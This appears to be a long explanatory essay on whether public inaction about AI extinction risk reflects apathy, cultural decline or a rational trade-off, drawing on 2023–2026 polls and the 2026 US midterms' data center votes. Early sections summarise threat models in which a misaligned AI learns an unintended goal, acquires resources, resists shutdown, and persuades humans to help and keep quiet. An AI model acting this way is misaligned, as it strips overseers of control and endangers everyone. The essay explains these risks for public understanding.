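# Public apathy toward extinction risk from AI: cultural decline or rational trade-off?

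## What apathy toward AI extinction risk means

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. Prominent AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies have publicly warned of it, and many people tell pollsters that they agree. Few of those people vote, protest or spend money because of that belief, and governments have done less than the warnings seem to call for. The public may be apathetic, perhaps because cultural decline has made people lose interest in their society's future. Or people may want what AI offers and accept some danger in exchange. Choosing between these explanations requires care with the word "apathy", because people may do nothing about a danger for many reasons, several of which are not failings.

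### The danger and the people who warn of it

On May 30, 2023, hundreds of researchers, executives and other public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a US non-profit, wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign, and neither did Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

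The sentence contains no probability, and the signatories would probably not agree on one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects some of their estimates: Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20% in 2023, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has given a 10–25% chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilization. These estimates fit existential risk better than extinction alone, since existential risk also includes outcomes that permanently destroy humanity's prospects without killing everyone. A 2023 survey also used a broader category than extinction. In it, 1,321 AI researchers gave their odds of extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers. Insiders have kept up the warnings since.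 Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recounts the most visible round, which Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off in September 2026.

Most of these warnings concern superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, and the usual fear is that people lose control of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), that would require a combination of systems that can undermine human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The propensity could come from ordinary training errors. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. It had learned an unintended goal, and the error was harmless because the agent could do very little.

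A much more capable AI system with a wrong goal might acquire resources and resist shutdown because both help with almost any goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that this requires neither hatred nor consciousness, but adds that not every capable AI must seek power. In a passage reprinted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), OpenAI's Sam Altman described such a machine as one that probably "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing something else.

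Losing control to a single rogue system is only one way AI could cause human extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends the killing: a state, an institution, a small group of individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. In its story where nobody intends it, machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels on farmland earn more than crops do, and most people starve.

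Killing everyone would be much harder than causing a disaster, because people live all over the planet and adapt. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, tested with two colleagues whether AI could do it, and described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They concluded that some people would survive a nuclear war or a pathogen that killed 99.99% of its victims. The pathogen would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could revive the species. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, and a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. To succeed, the AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade humans to help and keep quiet, and the means to keep operating without them. Vermeer concludes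 that this would be very hard but is "not absurd".

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI already in control would have no need to hurry. This seems right, but it shifts the disagreement from weapons to whether people would permanently lose control in the first place, and experts differ widely on that question.

### Five responses that come apart

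Suppose Joan, a pharmacist, hears about the 2023 statement and finds it plausible. She puts the chance that AI kills everyone this century at 5%. That belief alone determines very little about the rest of her response.

Worry is separate from a person's estimate of the risk. Pollsters measure concern by asking people how worried they are when they raise the subject, and Joan says "somewhat". An actuary might also put the risk at 5% and feel calm, while Joan's neighbor loses sleep over it without ever having estimated it.

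Apathy can also mean low salience, where salience is how readily a person names an issue unprompted or ranks it above others. If a pollster asks Joan for the country's biggest problem, she names the price of insulin. She can still agree with the 2023 statement, because calling something *a* global priority leaves room for a dozen others above it. The difference between ranking and belief also appears among people who reject the statement. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the research group Rethink Priorities asked such people for their reasons. Of these, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, while many others argued that other threats were closer at hand.

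Joan also says she would pay $60 a year in extra tax for a program that halved the risk. She might accept other sacrifices, such as waiting longer for new drugs that AI could help discover.

She could write to her member of Congress, vote on the issue, give money, join a march or turn down a job at an AI company, but she has done none of these.

None of this is contradictory. Joan's 5% won't lead her to act if she cannot think of anything that would help, and her worry may only make her switch off the radio. Even if AI rose to the top of her list, both candidates in her district might hold the same position on it, so she could not use it to choose between them. Her $60 is an answer about a tax that nobody has proposed, so she never has to pay it. People can also act against AI projects without worrying about extinction. Joan's brother campaigns against a data center because of the noise and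 has no opinion about extinction.

Researchers can measure several of these responses and still miss the last one. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. They asked participants for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, their confidence in that estimate, and their agreement with the wording of the 2023 statement.

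Before the talk, 57% put the risk at 40% or higher, yet 93% agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. So at least 36% of the group backed the priority while putting the risk below 40%. After the talk, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. These 89 people were a self-selected audience, so their answers should not be read as public opinion. The questionnaire also had no item on money, votes or any other intended act, so the results don't show whether the large change in belief would lead anyone to act.

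### When a weak response counts as apathy

Apathy is a response weaker than a person's own beliefs and values would warrant. Low concern alone does not establish it, and neither does inaction. A rough way to apply the definition is to compare what an act is worth, by the person's own lights, with what it costs:

*p* × *r* × *V* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability she gives to extinction, *r* is the share of that risk her act would remove, *V* is the value she places on avoiding extinction, and *c* is the value she places on what she would give up to act. If the left side is larger and she still does nothing, she is apathetic.

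Some invented numbers show how much depends on each term. Let Joan's *p* be 5%, and suppose that a letter to Congress would remove one billionth of the risk. If she values eight billion lives at $1 million each, the letter is worth $400,000 to her and she has no excuse for not writing it. If she counts only her own family, at $10 million in all, the same letter is worth a twentieth of a cent. (Joan may also refuse, on principle, to multiply tiny chances by enormous stakes. The definition allows that, so long as it is a rule she really holds.)

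Her colleague Carl shares the more generous valuation but thinks the chance of extinction is one in a billion. The letter is worth less than a cent to him, so he doesn't write it. Carl may be badly wrong about AI, but he is not apathetic, because his response matches his belief. Reproaching him for not caring would be a mistake, though evidence might change his mind. He would be at fault only if he had avoided the evidence because he would rather not know. Even then, his inaction would follow from his belief, and the fault would lie in how he came by it.

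*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%, but participants said the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing it became the highest priority. By that standard, someone can rank other problems above extinction without being apathetic. The same participants also thought that extinction prevention deserved greatly increased resources, so a society that spends little on it falls short of what they say they want, and that shortfall could reflect apathy.

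A weak response to extinction risk isn't apathy if it comes from a considered judgment, whether or not that judgment is right. On the day the statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, granted that recent progress had perhaps raised the chance of a rogue AI wiping out humanity. They still denied that preventing this was a global priority, because they thought other harms from AI were as important and much more urgent.

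They also argued that if the company leaders among the signatories really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centers at once. Since the leaders had not done so, most signatories probably thought the danger was some way off. This is a natural inference, but it infers belief from behavior. Applied to the general public, it would make apathy impossible by definition, because anyone who did nothing would be counted as not believing in the danger. Taking every poll answer at face value would instead make almost everyone look apathetic, since ticking a box takes no effort. A fair test needs evidence of belief other than the inaction itself, such as whether a person's answers stay consistent when the question changes.

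### The argument and its five candidate explanations

The charge of public apathy can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. The extinction risk from AI is serious.
2. People respond to it weakly.
3. Their response falls short of what they themselves believe and value.
4. The best explanation is X.

The accusation of apathy rests on the third premise. That premise does not depend on the first, because someone who believes in an imaginary danger and ignores it is still apathetic. The seriousness of the risk gives other people a reason to object to that apathy.

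Five explanations for public apathy recur in the debate. The simplest is disbelief. Another is the psychology of very large threats, including scope insensitivity, the tendency to value preventing a harm about the same no matter how many people it affects. A third is the collective action problem, where everyone benefits if all act, but each benefits more by leaving the work to others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists such coordination failures among the factors that make every AI risk worse, and notes that they can block action even when everyone agrees on the problem.

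According to the trade-off thesis, weak opposition to AI reflects a reasonable weighing of its dangers against its benefits. Vermeer defends a version of this thesis, writing that people care a great deal about the benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. According to the cultural decline thesis, weak concern shows that a society is losing its attachment to its own future.

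| Candidate for X | What holds people back | What it predicts and the others do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disbelief | They think the chance is close to zero | Inaction is confined to people who give near-zero odds; those who come to believe the warning start to act |
| Psychology of very large threats | The danger is too big and abstract to move them | People offer about as much to save a thousand lives as to save billions |
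| Collective action problem | Each person gains more by leaving the work to others | People who do nothing alone act once their own contribution would decide the outcome |
| Trade-off thesis | They expect the benefits to be worth the danger | Opposition grows when the expected benefits shrink, even though the perceived risk stays the same |
| Cultural decline thesis | They have stopped caring about the future | People value humanity's survival less than earlier generations did, and neglect other long-range dangers too |

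Several of these can be true of one person. Joan's silence fits at least three rows, and telling them apart requires changing one part of her situation at a time. If she would campaign for a pause once the new drugs stopped coming, the trade-off was holding her back. If she would write her letter once she learned that a committee was one letter short of holding a hearing, the collective action problem was holding her back.

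The candidate explanations also differ in whether they leave any apathy to explain. If disbelief or the trade-off thesis is right, the third premise is false, because people who doubt the danger, or who have weighed and accepted it, are responding as their beliefs and values warrant. If the psychological explanation is right, the premise is true, because people care about billions of lives but don't respond as if they do. If the cause is a collective action problem, each person may be acting sensibly while the public gets less protection than its members want.

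The cultural decline thesis is hard to reconcile with the definition of apathy above. If people have stopped valuing the future, their inaction matches their values, so they are not apathetic. A defender of the thesis has to show either that people still say they value the future but no longer act on it, or that their new values are worse, which is a moral claim that polls can't settle. People still seem to place some value on the future. In Coleman, Caviola and colleagues' *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, participants preferred a long human future with fewer people alive at a time, for example a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter and more crowded one. But this finding is about people today, and showing a decline requires a comparison with the past.

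## How many people believe AI could end humanity, and how worried they are

Whether inaction counts as apathy depends on what people believe, and polls are the main evidence of their beliefs. In American polls since August 2025, the share of people who take extinction risk from AI seriously has ranged from 16% to 73%. Much of this spread comes from differences in the questions.

### The polls of autumn 2026

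Days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company said publicly that there was a more than one in ten chance of AI killing everyone within ten years, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

From September 13 to 15, within a week of the resignation, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico, asking how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called this outcome "almost certain", while 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate.

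These add up to 63%, which the news site Common Dreams reported under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). But Public First had asked people to judge a risk, not to say whether they feared it. The 17% of American adults who chose the strongest answer apparently regard the destruction of humanity as almost certain, a far gloomier view than most AI researchers hold. Some of them surely mean it, but others may have chosen that answer to show that they dislike AI.

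On September 18, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. That worry includes harms far smaller than extinction.

The highest figure came on September 30, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a national sample of adults, 73% were concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 25% were not. The wording makes concern easy to report, because a person can worry about a potential threat while being fairly confident that humanity will survive.

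### How the question changes the answer

Other polls from 2026 seem to contradict these. The online magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, and only 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Public First found its 63% three and a half months later. Some people may have changed their minds after Coxon resigned, and registered voters don't perfectly represent all adults.

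The two pollsters set different thresholds, so both results could be right even if nobody changed their mind. A person who puts the risk at 10% can call it "moderate" and still think extinction unlikely. Counting only the "significant" and "almost certain" answers lowers Public First's total to 37%, much closer to The Argument's 27%.

Two surveys by YouGov, a large online polling firm, show an even wider gap. In mid-August, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. AI was chosen by 16%, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid. In late October, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely. The same person could give both answers if they thought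 AI was dangerous but considered three other threats more dangerous.

Offering a "not sure" option also affects the results. For *AI* (2026), YouGov asked 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2 how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found 18% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, for a total of 45%. Another 18% were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Excluding people without a view raises YouGov's figure to 54% and barely changes Quinnipiac's, so the gap between them shrinks from 28 points to about 20. Quinnipiac's softer wording, the September news or both could explain the rest.

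Joan, with her 5% and her "somewhat" worried, shows how one steady opinion can land on either side of these totals.

| Pollster and date | What counts toward the total | Total | Does Joan count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Yes |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of AI eventually destroying humanity | 63% | Perhaps |
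| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | At least "somewhat likely" that AI destroys humanity | 53% | Probably not |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 45% | Yes |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% | Probably not |
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% | Only if she thinks at most two causes are likelier |

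People usually appear to see much less risk when surveys ask for a number than when they ask whether something is "likely". In the studies by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, the median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. Yet in April 2023, 44% of YouGov's respondents said AI alone was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. If "likely" meant "more likely than not", these results would be consistent only if nearly everyone above the median thought humanity would probably go extinct. It seems more plausible that many people call anything they can readily imagine "somewhat likely".

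They may also be thinking of a much longer period. In the same April 2023 poll, 18% considered the end of the human race at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 51% within a thousand. When a question has no deadline, respondents can choose their own, and Public First's word "eventually" suggests a distant one. Someone who expects AI to end humanity in 2900 has much less reason to act now than someone who expects it by 2035, but both count toward the 63%.

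Naming a cause can also raise the figure. This is a framing effect, in which people respond differently to the same matter depending on how it is presented. YouGov first asked its 2023 respondents about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. It then named nine possible causes, and 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. Anyone concerned about nuclear extinction is also concerned about extinction, so at least 23% of respondents gave inconsistent answers. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more probable than the general claim that includes it.

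Something similar may have happened in early 2026. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) surveyed 2,177 adult citizens between February 18 and March 1 and found that 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. A month later, 45% were concerned about AI doing so. The difference is within sampling error, but one would expect the first figure to be higher, since AI is only one of the technologies that might end the human race.

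Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster presents, probably inflates some of these totals as well. In the Yahoo News survey, 63% thought it likely that AI would advance beyond human control. Android Central reported that 61% also thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% of respondents must have called both likely. Both could be true if people lost control of a machine less intelligent than they are, but it would be surprising if a quarter of the public had that scenario in mind. Pollsters could reduce the problem by making people choose between opposing statements.

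Some changes in wording make little difference to poll results. YouGov's first poll on the subject, of 20,810 adults in April 2023, asked about extinction right after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected that this primed people to worry. The firm's second poll that month dropped the earlier question, asked about AI alongside eight other threats, and put the concern question only to people who did not consider extinction by AI impossible. The total share who were concerned was 46% in both polls. Support for a six-month pause in AI development also varied by only four points, from 57% to 61%, across different wordings of a separate question.

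Most people who do nothing about the danger must have some reason other than flat disbelief. In 2023 only 10% called it impossible for AI to end humanity, and in September 2026 only a quarter of Quinnipiac's respondents were unconcerned. The reason could still be that they believe in the danger only weakly. Perhaps a quarter of Americans expect AI to end humanity, judging by The Argument's poll, and many of the rest seem to put the chance at something like Joan's 5%, or to feel a vaguer unease that they have never turned into a number.

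### Concern since 2023

Long-run comparable opinion data on AI are rare, as Our World in Data notes. YouGov's question about "the end of the human race" is among the few repeated often enough to show a trend. In April 2023, soon after an open letter from technology leaders called for a pause, 46% of respondents were concerned. That figure fell to 36% in the poll of November 27 to December 3, 2024, described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* YouGov found concern rising again by June 2025, and it reached 45% in the spring of 2026.

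Over three years, AI became far more capable, but the public ended up about as worried as it had been at the start. The dip in 2024 suggests that concern changes with the news at least as much as with the technology, though a handful of polls isn't enough to be sure.

Overall concern was stable, but who was worried changed. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, the share of liberals who are concerned has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals would raise the national total unless moderates had become much less worried, so overall concern is probably higher now than in 2023. Quinnipiac's 73% can't be used to measure the increase because it comes from a different question.

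### Who worries most

The political divide is recent, and its size depends on how pollsters group people. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about AI ending the human race, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of that size. Among independents, the figure was 38%, partly because 22% of them were unsure. Later that year, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters told Public First that the risk was at least moderate, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. Party and ideology overlap only partly, so some of the 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives may come from grouping people by ideology rather than by party.

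The parties differ more on a broader question about the risks of AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called those risks "very serious" in a poll of September 18 to 21. Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, and his supporters may be following him, but a majority of his voters still see at least a moderate risk.

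The format of a question can even change which party appears more concerned about AI. When YouGov asked for the likeliest causes of extinction in August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. But 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

The age gap in concern about AI ending humanity closed between April 2023 and the spring of 2026. The share of adults under 30 who were concerned fell from 60% to 43%, while the share among those 65 or older rose from 30% to 44%. The groups in the later poll are small (283 and 209 people), but chance would rarely erase a 30-point gap.

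Young adults' concern about AI kept rising in the meantime, as did their worry about losing jobs to it, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, a Pew Research Center report (McClain and Park, 2026). General unease and fear of extinction can evidently move in opposite directions in the same age group, so a poll about one is poor evidence about the other.

Fear that AI could end humanity does not seem to come from ignorance of AI. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about this, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, the share concerned was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% overall. Some of the 2023 difference may reflect age, if younger people used the tools more. People who say they know a lot about AI may also be those who follow the news, where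 the warnings appear.

In the spring of 2026, college graduates were about as likely as everyone else to be concerned (43% to 46%). The two groups differed more in their other answers, with graduates more likely to be "not at all" concerned (21% to 13%) and less likely to be unsure (10% to 22%).

The research group Clearer Thinking measured 16 worries about AI. Its model, which drew on demographic traits, explained only 8% of the variation in overall concern, and political alignment had no significant effect. The September 2026 polls are less consistent with the finding on political alignment, at least for extinction.

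### Extinction beside misuse, jobs and privacy

People worry less about extinction than about nearly every other AI danger that pollsters ask about. When YouGov asked people in spring 2026 how concerned they were about a series of outcomes, they were far less concerned about extinction than about the others.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
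| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| Erosion of personal privacy | 54% | 81% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 45% |

This ordering doesn't show that people consider deepfakes worse than extinction. YouGov asked how concerned they were about each possibility, and people can be more concerned about a harm they have already seen than about a far greater one they think improbable. Respondents also didn't have to choose between the six possibilities, so if someone was "very concerned" about all of them, we can't tell which concerned them most.

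When Quinnipiac made people choose in its September 2026 poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Most Americans therefore see people as the main danger, whereas many of the best-known warnings are about losing control of superintelligence. This doesn't mean the majority is worried only about everyday harms. Misuse can kill everyone too, as in some of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, and the 52% presumably includes people who fear an engineered plague as well as people who fear fraud.

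Job loss is a more familiar worry, and it is growing. In a Pew survey of June 22 to 28, 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to leave fewer jobs for humans over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% expected a decrease in jobs.

People are much less worried about how AI will affect them personally. Only 36% of the workers in YouGov's spring poll were concerned that AI might cost them their job, hours or pay. Among all respondents, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but 19% thought it would affect their own life a lot. If people expect even job losses to happen mostly to others, they may be very concerned about AI without feeling personally threatened by it.

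### Trust in the people giving the warning

Many of the best-known warnings come from people who run AI companies, and most Americans have little or no trust in those leaders. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in them, 29% had "not so much", and only 3% had a lot. Trust in businesses that use AI is low too. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

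A fair number of people seem to distrust AI leaders but still consider their warnings about the end of humanity sincere. In Public First's poll, about half of respondents thought the leaders believed what they were saying, while 26% thought they talked about the end of humanity to make their products look more powerful or important. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's sample had even some trust in these leaders. The comparison is rough because it spans two polls. The two views are compatible, since a person may distrust executives because they keep building something they sincerely describe as deadly.

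### Other countries

Almost all of this evidence is American. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes toward AI published between 2011 and 2025. The United States was the subject of 28.3% of them, Germany of 9.6%, the United Kingdom of 9.2% and China of 8.4%. Only about one in ten compared several countries. Almost none of the empirical studies covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, so research on fear of an even more powerful superintelligence is likely to be scarcer still.

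General unease about AI is easier to compare. In a 25-country Pew survey published in 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. The American figure was 52% by June 2026. Unease is growing in Britain too, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after the September warnings.

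Pew's question covers jobs, privacy, schooling and everything else that people associate with AI, and it compares their worry with their excitement. The results therefore don't show that Americans are three times as afraid of extinction as South Koreans. A South Korean who expects great things from AI might give extinction the same 5% chance that Joan does.

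## Whether worry changes votes, protest and daily behaviour

The US midterm elections on November 3, 2026, were a good test of whether worry about extinction from AI changes votes. They came eight weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic and about a month after Quinnipiac found 73% of adults concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Voters did turn against the AI industry, rejecting data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, almost everywhere they were on the ballot. But the cost of living mattered more to most voters, and there is little sign that many voted on extinction.

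### AI among voters' priorities

Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters depend heavily on how pollsters asked. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports two of the main pre-election polls. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects several others, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a post-election poll.

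| Poll | What counts toward the figure | AI or data centers | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NBC exit poll, November | AI and data centers a "crucial" or "major" factor in the vote for Congress | 56% | Government corruption, 90% |
| AP-NORC, October 8–12 | AI among the most important issues in the vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Gallup, October 1–19 | Data-center construction "extremely important" to the vote | 30% | Iran, 47% |
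| AP Voter Poll, November | AI data centers "crucial" to the vote | About 25% | Cost of living, about 50% |
| TrueDot.ai, October 29 | Data centers the single most important issue | 3% | 14th of 15 issues |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI as what drove the vote | 1% | Last of the options |

AP-NORC's respondents could name as many issues as they liked, so choosing AI didn't require leaving out another issue. About a third of adults (35%) included AI among their top issues, while 84% named the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran.

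Gallup had registered voters rate each issue separately, which has the same drawback. The economy, health care and Iran ranked highest, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). Half of registered voters called the economy extremely important, and half said the same of health care, according to *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026). By comparison, 30% is high for the construction of a type of building, but voters can feel strongly about that construction without having any view on superintelligence.

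Questions that allow only one answer show priorities better, and AI does badly on them. In YouGov's tracking of the most important issue, inflation led jobs and the economy by 19 points and immigration by 23 on the eve of the election. But such questions don't show how people rank anything below their first choice. Joan, who names the price of insulin, would give the same answer whether AI was her second worry or her fortieth. The Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of November 20–23 therefore also includes, besides its question on the most important issue, separate questions on whether AI is advancing too quickly and whether to regulate it more.

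Cygnal's 1% is the lowest figure and the hardest to interpret. Brent Buchanan, who founded the Republican polling firm, gave it in a webinar a week after the election, calling AI "literally the bottom option". The result depends on which other options respondents were given. Someone angry that a data center might raise her power bill could easily have picked the cost of living instead of AI.

None of these questions mentioned extinction. But a voter who chose mainly because of extinction risk would presumably have picked AI from Cygnal's list, so the 1% who did is a rough upper limit on the share who voted mainly for that reason. Some of the other 99% might vote on extinction risk if the candidates clearly disagreed about it.

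The high figures look inflated too. In a poll paid for by OpenAI, TrueDot.ai randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported any influence. Many people will evidently say an issue influenced their vote when a pollster assumes it did.

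NBC also asked voters directly how much AI and data centers had mattered, so its 56% is probably inflated in a similar way. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) read the exit polls as showing that a majority of voters considered data centers a top issue. Lundry calls it an affordability election in which data centers were the part voters could see. The one-answer questions support Lundry's view, as does the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). About twice as many of those voters called the cost of living crucial as called data centers crucial, judging by the figures in Lundry and in EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026).

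Party voting offers another check on whether worry changes votes, and it doesn't rely on people's accounts of their own motives. In the CBS exit poll, 62% of Republicans opposed having a data center in their community. Opponents of data centers as a whole mostly backed Democrats, but Republicans voted predominantly for Republican candidates (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). Republicans' opposition to data centers therefore rarely outweighed their party loyalty.

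### Data centers on the ballot

Voters responded strongly when data centers were on the ballot. The election tracker Ballotpedia counted 41 local measures on November 3, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). Voters approved 27 restrictive measures, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and defeated 13 that would have favored data centers.

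Two other counts both come to 46 of 47 by coincidence. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) adds six earlier votes to Ballotpedia's 41, while Lundry found 47 measures on November 3 alone. The two trackers evidently use different criteria. For example, Lundry lists seven moratoriums in Maine, and Ballotpedia lists three.

Most of the contests were lopsided. In Lundry's count, the side favoring restrictions took about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. It won 88% of the vote in Morgan County, Illinois, and 83% in Alhambra, a city of 80,000 near Los Angeles.

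These places are not a random sample of the country. Residents of some of them had gathered signatures to force a vote, so opposition was already organized. But the national exit polls suggest the rest of the country isn't very different. NBC and CBS both found 76% of voters opposed to a data center in their community, though the two networks have long shared an exit poll, so this may be one result reported twice. The AP Voter Poll, a separate survey, found about three-quarters opposed.

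The one exception on November 3 was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against review requirements for large projects. Greenwood (2026) notes in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the measure would not have affected the data center already planned there, and that the mayor objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centers.

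Clarksville, Arkansas, is a more interesting exception. On December 1, its voters approved up to $55 billion in industrial revenue bonds for a $6.6 billion data center project (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The vote covered two measures, so Ballotpedia's tally for the year should now stand at 46 of 49, with votes in Hollis, Maine, and Mandan, North Dakota, still to come. Construction had begun earlier in the year, and the vote was about financing, not whether to build. People may be less inclined to fight a project already under construction.

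Politicians noticed the hostility to data centers before the election. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promoted his state as a center for Google's AI data centers. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* recounts that he had paused data center construction by the end of the campaign, but he still lost. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans.

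It's hard to know how much data centers contributed to those wins. Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats by November 5, and a swing that large would have elected many candidates whatever their views on data centers.

### Bills, water, land and AI itself

Some votes against data centers may be votes against AI, but polling suggests that most of the objection is to living near one. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centers across the nation, 40% supported them and 40% opposed them. Opposition rose to 52% for data centers in New Jersey and 65% for data centers in their own town. If fear of extinction were behind the opposition, location should hardly matter, because a dangerous system trained in Virginia threatens people in New Jersey just as much as one trained down the road. Some people may feel entitled to a say only over their own town, but the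 gap seems too large for that to explain most of it.

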